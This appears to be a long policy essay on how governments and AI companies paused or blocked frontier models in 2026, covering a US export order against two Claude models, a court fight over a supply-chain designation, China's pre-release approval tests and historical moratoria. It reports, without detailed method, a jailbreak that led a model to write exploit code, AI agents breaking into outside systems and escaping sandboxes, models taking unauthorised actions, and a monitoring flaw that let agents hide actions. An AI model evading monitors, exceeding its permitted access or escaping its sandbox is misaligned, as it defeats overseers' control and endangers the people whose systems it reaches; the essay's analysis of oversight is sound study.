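On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The review would let a developer ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Trump had pulled an earlier draft in May, partly because its review period was longer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*.

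The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualified, so developers couldn't look up the threshold. Developers and officials would choose the trusted partners together, which gave the government a say in who could use the strongest models first.

The White House added that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials couldn't cite the order as a legal basis for requiring a licence, but they could still restrict a model under some other law. The order also gave companies no rights they could enforce in court. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, wondered whether the government would use the review timetable to impose "soft mandates".

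That same day, OpenAI went further than the order and called for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, while Anthropic praised the order, The Decoder reported.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had strict filters against hacking requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners could use it, for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get round Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

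Amazon's researchers did find a narrower way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's security team told the White House, according to InfoQ (2026). Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but it also develops competing ones. That was a good reason to get a second opinion on Amazon's report, though it doesn't make the report wrong.

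Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had written to Dario Amodei that both models were now subject to export controls. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country as an export, so the controls could apply to people in California. Fortune (2026) noted that the order even covered Anthropic staff who weren't citizens. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

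Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The government reportedly issued it because it considered the jailbreak a threat to national security. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, the White House also worried about China getting access to Mythos.

Anthropic replied that evening that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with such a weakness would stop nearly all new releases.

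Anthropic's fuller account on 30 June was slightly less reassuring, because it was the first to mention the code for exploiting a vulnerability. But Anthropic had also given the same task to eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap one, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If those tests were sound, the ban denied attackers almost nothing. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government may have had classified evidence to the contrary.

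On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic made Fable public again on 1 July. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier the White House had said it did not require preclearance.

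Anthropic had made one clear change to the product by training a new filter with the government's help. The filter blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refused harmless coding requests more often. According to the company, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought the old safeguards were strong, even though their supposed failure had led to the ban.

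The company also made four promises to the government:

- earlier access to its most advanced models, with Anthropic engineers to help the testers
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic doesn't describe these as conditions for lifting the controls. The first two would be useful under any system of oversight. The third is more awkward, because a company may seem to be paying for approval if it offers resources to a government that has just unblocked its product.

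Lutnick's announcement, as Gold quotes it, didn't explain what risk his department had found or what standard Fable had met. Gold called the risks the two sides had worked on "undisclosed". Another developer could learn from the episode that the government might block its model, but not how to prevent that.

### Who made the decision

The Commerce Department issued the order, but people elsewhere in the government seem to have shaped it. Transformer cites a Politico report that names seven officials who took part in the early discussions:

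- Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director
- Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary
- Lutnick and his under secretary for industry and security, Jeffrey Kessler
- Will Scharf, Richard Walters and Walker Barrett, who worked for the president in the White House.

The group had some relevant knowledge, since Kessler's office runs export controls and Cairncross works on cybersecurity, but nobody on the list has a job testing AI models. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence, and its head at the time, Chris Fall, did not meet Anthropic and administration officials for technical talks until the following Monday.

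Influence within the administration also shaped the decision to reopen access. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore the models. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, pushed for demands friendlier to industry and closer to the views of David Sacks, the president's former AI czar. Sacks wrote that the administration hoped for a fix and wanted Fable back "as soon as possible".

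The decision depended on whether the jailbreak let people do anything dangerous that they couldn't already do with another public model. CAISI could have answered that factual question within days. If the answer was no, senior politicians had little left to weigh, even though they normally make decisions with such large consequences for trade and security.

### OpenAI's turn

The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". According to Transformer, the administration delayed the model and then approved it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July.

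OpenAI objected to officials choosing its customers as well as to the delay. Officials who choose a company's customers also decide which banks and hospitals can find the holes in their own software before criminals do, and which have to wait. An official could base that choice on risk or on who had asked the right person. Because officials had made a request rather than issued an order, OpenAI had nothing it could easily challenge in court.

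The restriction on GPT-5.6 is also evidence that the administration was not simply punishing Anthropic in June. Many people suspected a grudge, because the government had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic since the winter. The administration did treat the two companies differently, making a request to OpenAI before its release but giving Anthropic an order three days after.

### The supply-chain designation

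US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It thought that existing law did not yet adequately cover such surveillance and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

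The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that on 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

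Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination four days later.

The Pentagon's worry was reasonable. Commanders can't rely on a tool in their plans if its maker may decide that it should refuse certain lawful operations, and Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Anthropic answered that its restrictions were only contract terms. It had no technical means to enforce them on the military and couldn't see how the military used the model. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

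Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had abandoned its main technical claim, that Anthropic had a back door into Claude once the military had installed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was a lack of "trust", which officials based on the company's criticism of them in the press. Lin ruled that they had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond before penalizing it. But she agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

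But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation by two votes to one under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the department considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the legal question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", although it had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions.

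The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Nearly every software supplier could do the same. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the statute more narrowly, as not covering "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

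Both rulings stand for now. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the California court's permanent injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force and bars contractors from using Claude in covered defence work. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, calling the order of events "conclusion first and justification later", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three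 major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

The designation didn't stop Anthropic from releasing anything, so it is only indirect evidence about government control over releases. But a developer that has watched a rival lose its defence business after an argument with the Pentagon will be more reluctant to refuse a "voluntary" request to delay a model.

The White House has since put some of its expectations in writing. According to Mondaq's summary, a presidential memorandum of 5 June requires that no company be able to disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's prior agreement. That rule is clear enough for a supplier to decide whether to bid. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policies, which is vague enough to cover another public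 quarrel.

### China's approval system

China has the kind of release rules that the United States lacked. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before it offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Most chatbots fall into this category.

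A technical document from February 2024 set three scored tests for companies' models. It listed 31 risks and required each company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering them. Most of its rules went into a national standard that took effect in November 2025.

| Test | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that cover the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of the answers are acceptable |
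| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

Under the third test, a model can't pass just by refusing every question about Chinese history or politics. This is a sensible check on excessive caution, and American regulators have often lacked such a check.

The CAC counted 302 services registered under the system by the end of 2024, including 238 registered that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Most were not frontier models, and many were probably built on other companies' models. Even so, the figures are evidence that a state can require approval before release without bringing the industry to a halt.

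But the first group of risks on the list is political. It consists of content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or split the country. The list also covers discrimination, trade secrets and privacy, so the CAC uses the same procedure to protect users from data leaks and to protect the Communist Party from criticism. The CAC is both a party office and a state one, and it runs much of the country's online censorship. A company that wants to sell its chatbot must comply with the political rules as well as the safety rules.

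Reviewers have kept a lot of discretion, even with detailed standards. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were questioning models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller companies about politically sensitive subjects. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what might be wrong, made some guesses and passed on the second attempt, after months.

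China's system is also weaker on the dangers that worry supporters of frontier regulation. It has shown that a government can control what AI tells the public, but controlling what AI can do takes different skills. The 2023 measures exempt models that developers don't offer to the public in China, so they wouldn't have applied to an accident like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test. The scored tests mostly cover what a chatbot writes, not whether an agent might break out of its test environment.

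### Power without rules

The American cases went wrong in similar ways, and the main problem was how officials used the power to stop a release rather than the power itself. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". It complained that officials had used the power without any such process.

| Case | Published criteria | Reasons | Time limit | Review by someone else |
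|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos | None | A letter without details, by Anthropic's account | None announced | Very limited |
| GPT-5.6 | None | The model's advanced capabilities | None announced | None, since it was a request |
| Supply-chain designation | A broad definition in each statute | A short memorandum, mostly after the fact | None announced | Two courts, which disagreed |
| Chinese registration | Detailed | Sometimes unclear | Can take months | Weak, since the CAC answers to the party |

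Congress exempted the Commerce Department's export-control decisions, including the order on Fable and Mythos, from the general law that lets courts overturn unreasonable agency actions. Anthropic could still have argued in court that the order was unconstitutional or exceeded the department's powers, but those claims are harder to win, and it negotiated instead.

Without criteria, other developers couldn't tell whether their own models were at risk. Officials also gave no reasons for the order, so nobody could settle whether it was about a jailbreak or the feud with the Pentagon. The evidence points mostly to the jailbreak, since OpenAI also faced restrictions and senior officials wanted Fable back on sale, but a written explanation would have been better than guesswork. In September, Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic because it had done as officials asked, which suggests that the company's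 cooperation mattered as well as its safeguards.

Published rules protect companies from arbitrary treatment, but they don't protect the public if the government uses them for its own political aims. China's regulator publishes far better criteria than the Commerce Department did, and companies can largely predict what it will forbid, but it forbids political speech. The criteria therefore also have to concern real dangers rather than opinions.

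### The argument from emergency

Someone who trusts officials more could defend how the government acted in June. On a Friday evening, it had a report that people could turn a publicly available commercial model into a hacking tool. A published standard might have taken months to write, and explaining the jailbreak publicly could have taught it to attackers. Acting informally also made the ban quick to reverse. Anthropic got Fable back in less than three weeks, while its lawsuits over the designation took more than five months to produce a ruling in California and more than six in Washington.

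This argument justifies the first few days of the ban much better than the rest. Suppose the shutdown costs the public $20 million a day, and the model would do $100 million of harm a day if the jailbreak is as bad as officials fear. The shutdown is worthwhile as long as the chance that the jailbreak is that bad is above 20%. An official who puts the chance at 50% on Friday should order the shutdown, which saves $30 million a day on average. If a weekend of tests lowers the chance to 5%, the expected harm falls to $5 million a day, and each further day of closure loses $15 million on average.

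The figures are invented, but the order of events is realistic. Anthropic said on the first evening that other models could do what the report described. CAISI's staff could have checked that claim quickly, and officials could have given Anthropic their evidence in writing without telling the public how the jailbreak worked. Officials may have had a good reason to keep the ban for 18 days, but they have not given one.

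The emergency argument is even weaker for the supply-chain designation. Judge Lin found that the government had shown no urgency that would excuse it from hearing Anthropic first. Right after the announcement, the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract and told the company "we are very close here". It also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government. It refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against judges managing military procurement "during an active military conflict". That is a serious reason for courts to be careful, but it would apply to almost any wartime decision by the Pentagon.

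Export controls were also poorly suited to the supposed emergency. If Anthropic had been able to check users' citizenship, the order would have left American criminals free to use the jailbreak. The order also took Mythos away from people who were using it for defence. InfoQ reported that Mythos had already found 23,019 security issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity.

A law designed for unsafe releases could have let officials suspend Fable alone, or demand a stricter filter within a day. Because they had no such law, they used a foreign trade law, and the result was broader than the danger required and harder to challenge. This supports giving a public body a proper power to stop a release. But Anthropic's draft bill, which leaves the decision to a judge and sets a high bar for harm, might be too weak. On 12 June the Commerce Department had verbal evidence and a report at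 most three days old, so it would probably have lost in court that day even if the danger had been real.

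## Whether pauses end and temporary powers are given up

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, but no rule required it to. A pause on frontier AI would give someone the same discretion over when to end it, for months or years. Past moratoria on other technologies are the best evidence of how people use that discretion, although they are few and differ a lot.

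Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who warned in 2023 of an indefinite pause, sorts past moratoria into two groups. Some end fairly quickly, such as the halt to some recombinant DNA research in 1974, the US funding pause on certain virus research in 2014 and the Food and Drug Administration's limits on genetic screening in 2013. Others become bans that may never end, such as the moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958, the bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable genes, and Germany's nuclear shutdown of 2011. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that a legal restriction with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

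Barnett's main reason is that a government that demanded proof of safety before lifting a pause would keep extending it. Nobody can currently prove that a new system is safe, because a dangerous model might hide its intentions even from careful examiners.

One of his own cases, the moratorium on nuclear testing, fits neither group. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. A treaty in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere but still allowed them underground. A pause between rivals can end because one of them abandons it, and negotiators of an AI treaty should probably worry more about that than about a pause that lasts forever.

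### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues feared the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years other researchers had found an easy way to move genes into bacteria, which meant many laboratories could soon try similar experiments.

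In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere, in a letter in *Science*, to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories had no power to enforce the request, but there is no well-known case of anyone defying it.

They also planned how the halt would end, calling for an international conference and asking the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, to set up an advisory committee. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. These included physical precautions, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones. The researcher Roy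 Curtiss spent the following months breeding a strain of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

In June 1976, the NIH turned this approach into guidelines that set four levels of physical containment and still prohibited several kinds of experiment. The NIH could withdraw a grant from anyone who broke the rules, but it had no such power over private companies, which complied voluntarily.

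The new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) then spent several years recommending looser rules, with good reason. In 1977 biologists discovered that most animal genes contain stretches that bacteria can't remove, which made it much less likely that a bacterium would produce a dangerous animal protein by accident. That summer a group of specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become an epidemic germ. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH tested the original fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* in a maximum-containment laboratory and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

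The NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially from the start of 1979, and by the mid-1980s most experiments no longer needed its approval in advance. But the NIH committee kept the remaining rules binding on its own profession, rejecting a proposal in 1982 to make them voluntary.

Biologists wanted to get back to work and could have been too lenient with themselves, but outside scrutiny made that harder. The committee met in public, and in 1978 Joseph Califano, the health secretary, insisted on more members from outside the field. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It extended the moratorium once and lifted it in early 1977, after a board of ordinary residents had heard both sides and recommended extra safeguards.

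The RAC gave up most of its old work and moved on to human gene therapy, where it reviewed individual trials before they could begin. The NIH ended the RAC's power to approve trials in 1997 and replaced the committee in 2019 with one that gives general advice on new biotechnology. Gene therapy did need supervision, though a critic could call the RAC's 45 years a clear example of a temporary body finding itself new work. After a teenager, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial in 1999, officials found that researchers had failed to report hundreds of serious adverse events to the NIH promptly.

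Berg's colleagues could put social pressure on anyone who published in journals, but not on a military laboratory that published nothing, and this gap in the halt matters for AI. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was secretly starting to use the same techniques to develop biological weapons.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered bird flu so that it passed between ferrets through the air. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause of this work, which was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year.

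The US government's own pause followed a run of laboratory accidents. In the summer of 2014, dozens of government workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious in mammals, and asked researchers to stop existing work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let 10 of them continue, five on flu and five on MERS.

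The White House tied the end of the pause to a new policy on which experiments to fund. A federal advisory board on biosecurity spent a year and a half on the question, aided by a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The consultants could model how a virus would spread after an accident much better than they could estimate how often laboratory workers make mistakes, because nobody had collected good data on that. In May 2016 the board advised that only a small share of this research needed extra review. The health department adopted its new review system in December 2017, and the pause ended the same day, after more than three years.

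Unlike the RAC, the committee that followed met in private, and the health department did not name its members. Its approval of work by Fouchier and Kawaoka became public only because *Science* magazine reported it in 2019. The committee considered just three projects in its first four years. It could review only what the funding agencies sent it, and those agencies decided which of their own grants met the definition.

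One grant it never saw went to EcoHealth Alliance, a research group that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH staff had decided that the group's work on bat coronaviruses was outside the definition, but told the group to report at once if an altered virus grew much faster than expected. In 2021, the NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. The NIH also said the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have turned into it.

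This committee used so little of its power that its record gives more reason to worry about weak oversight than about officials hoarding power, as critics of an AI pause expect. The body left in place after a pause may be too weak to justify lifting the pause.

The pause also came back in May 2025. The Biden administration had written a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May, but on 5 May President Trump ordered his officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. They missed the deadline, so researchers had to keep waiting for officials to finish writing a policy. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also makes finishing a policy one of the conditions for ending its halt.

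### Germany's three months

On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, announced a three-month moratorium on a recent law that let German reactors run for an average of 12 extra years. The next day the federal and state governments agreed to shut the seven oldest reactors during the moratorium, and an eighth, already out of service, stayed off.

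Merkel asked two groups for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, made up of technical experts, reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power cuts, although some older ones had no proven protection against a crash by even a small aircraft. It gave no technical reason to close the whole fleet at once. A new ethics commission of 17 people, including church leaders, academics and the head of a chemical company, recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade because Germany had less risky ways to make electricity.

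By the end of May, Merkel's coalition had agreed on a phase-out. On 30 June the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, approved it by 513 votes to 79. The eight idle reactors never restarted, and the last of the other nine closed in April 2023, a few months later than planned because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The moratorium gave the German government time to return to a policy that most Germans already preferred. Germany had decided on a nuclear phase-out in 2002, and Merkel's extension of reactor lifetimes had replaced it only a few months before Fukushima. Voters also made their wishes plain on 27 March, when her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for nearly 58 years. A Green became its premier. Barnett reads the moratorium as a temporary measure that became entrenched, which is fair but leaves out this history.

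Ministers also gained little power from it. The new law fixed a closing date for each reactor, so nobody needed an official's permission, and pleasing an official could not win anyone an exemption. The restriction became permanent, but most of the government's discretion over it disappeared. The recombinant DNA case was nearly the reverse, because researchers got their freedom back and the committee stayed.

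The courts corrected some of the mistakes made in haste, but slowly. In 2013 judges in the state of Hesse ruled that the order to shut two reactors at Biblis had been unlawful, partly because officials had not given the operator a hearing first. In 2021 the German government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion for losses caused by the nuclear phase-out, but no reactors reopened as a result.

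### The ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of why governments keep emergency powers in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. In a crisis, people demand action and the state expands. Afterwards it shrinks, but it stays larger than it was before and larger than it would have become without the crisis. Higgs called this a ratchet, and thought it happened partly because officials and contractors defend the programmes that employ them, and partly because people get used to powers they would once have resisted.

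Spending figures give Higgs's thesis only modest support. Federal spending rose from about 10% of the American economy in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, then fell to 11–12% by 1948. But Higgs cared more about powers than budgets. The number of Americans who paid income tax rose roughly tenfold during the war, and in 1943 Congress made employers deduct the tax from wages, a system it kept after the war.

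A fair test also has to allow for growth that would have happened anyway. If an agency's budget was growing by 3% a year before a crisis, that trend alone would make it about 16% larger after five years. Only growth beyond that is evidence of a ratchet, and historians can rarely estimate the earlier trend with much confidence.

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933, and that about 470 legal provisions gave the president extra powers because of them. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. An emergency now ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

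Renewal has been easy. By 2025 presidents had declared more than 80 emergencies under the act, and about 50 were still in force. Presidents have kept renewing the oldest, which Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979 over the hostages in Iran. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement, but after a Supreme Court decision in 1983 it needed either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023 with President Biden's signature, about a month before he had planned to end it.

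The total makes the situation sound worse than it is, because most of these emergencies support sanctions against particular foreigners. But an annual expiry date is still a very weak limit if the person who holds the power can renew it alone by signing a notice.

Sunset clauses, which make a power lapse unless the legislature votes to keep it, are a stronger safeguard. Congress attached one to 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, which it passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2006 it made 14 of the 16 permanent. The other two covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and access to business records. Congress repeatedly extended them until March 2020, when they lapsed because the two houses and President Trump couldn't agree on terms. That was more than 18 years after the act passed, and investigators could still use both powers in older cases.

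The votes did more good once legislators knew what they were voting on. When Congress renewed the business-records provision in 2011, most of the public did not know that the government was relying on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked the programme's existence in 2013. A federal oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation, and in May 2015 an appeals court held that the statute didn't authorise it. The provision expired on 1 June, and the next day Congress renewed it in a narrower form that ended the bulk collection. The expiry date gave critics an opportunity, but they also needed the leak, the board's review and the court's ruling.

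A president can sometimes keep a power after the law granting it expires. When the main US export-control statute lapsed in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency and kept the controls in place under another law. Congress didn't pass a permanent replacement until 2018. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic was also an export control.

Temporary powers sometimes end on time. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers had ended by the end of March 2022. Higgs's ratchet, the tendency of governments to keep powers gained in a crisis, seems strongest for powers that governments find useful every day and that place little burden on most voters. Surveillance fits this description, but a halt to frontier AI doesn't, because it would deny the government better models and annoy a rich industry. If the pattern holds,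 governments will be keener to keep the chip registers and inspection rights that enforce an AI pause than to keep the pause itself.

### The pauses that companies ran in 2026

AI companies have paused some of their own work, which provides some direct evidence about how pauses end in this industry. In each case, the company decided when to stop and restart, and the pause did not bind anyone else.

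After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the paused work one job at a time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then, while it collected evidence from smaller runs. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* post.

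Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI also set a useful rule for smaller pauses. If its monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, without requiring anyone to prove that the whole model is safe.

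The September pause was wider but shorter. It began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and restricted internet access. It concluded that agents had no trivial way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them, which is a fairly modest standard.

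The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For the three weeks before that, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought training was still paused.

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to review part of its safety system. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, which the company had the right to redact.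 The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their review can't establish whether OpenAI was right to resume training in October.

Anthropic also stopped some of its work that summer. On 14 August it had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. After those incidents, the company had halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning on them for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, but some of the riskiest was still paused. The two statements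 may be consistent, since the company never stopped all training of its best models, but outsiders heard about the pause after it was largely over.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Amodei, its CEO, wrote that no incident prompted the decision and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his argument that six weeks is a lot in a race where American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

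Anthropic will extend its delay in training a new model if it isn't satisfied with its security progress by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. It has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. The company says the training delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

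A blog post on the delay, *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The critic still believes the company postponed something, because Anthropic had told prospective investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law may therefore have been the strongest outside check on any of these pauses, though it protects shareholders and does not address whether a model is safe to train.

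| Pause | What ended it, or will end it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its own security changes and smaller test runs | Some of its monitoring, but not the decision to restart |
| OpenAI, September | Repairs after attacks by its own agents | Little, and the company announced the restart three weeks late |
| Anthropic, summer | Its own review, with some training still paused on 31 August | Little, and the company disclosed it when it was mostly over |
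| Anthropic, from November | Its own satisfaction with security and alignment | What it tells investors, and whatever its evaluators may publish |

Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle confirm when the training starts and what has changed by then. They would be more useful if they could also publish any disagreement with the company's decision.

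None of these pauses seems likely to become a ban. The obvious danger is that commercial pressure will lead a company to restart too early. Barnett's worry applies to governments, which lose much less than companies do by waiting.

### What went with an orderly end

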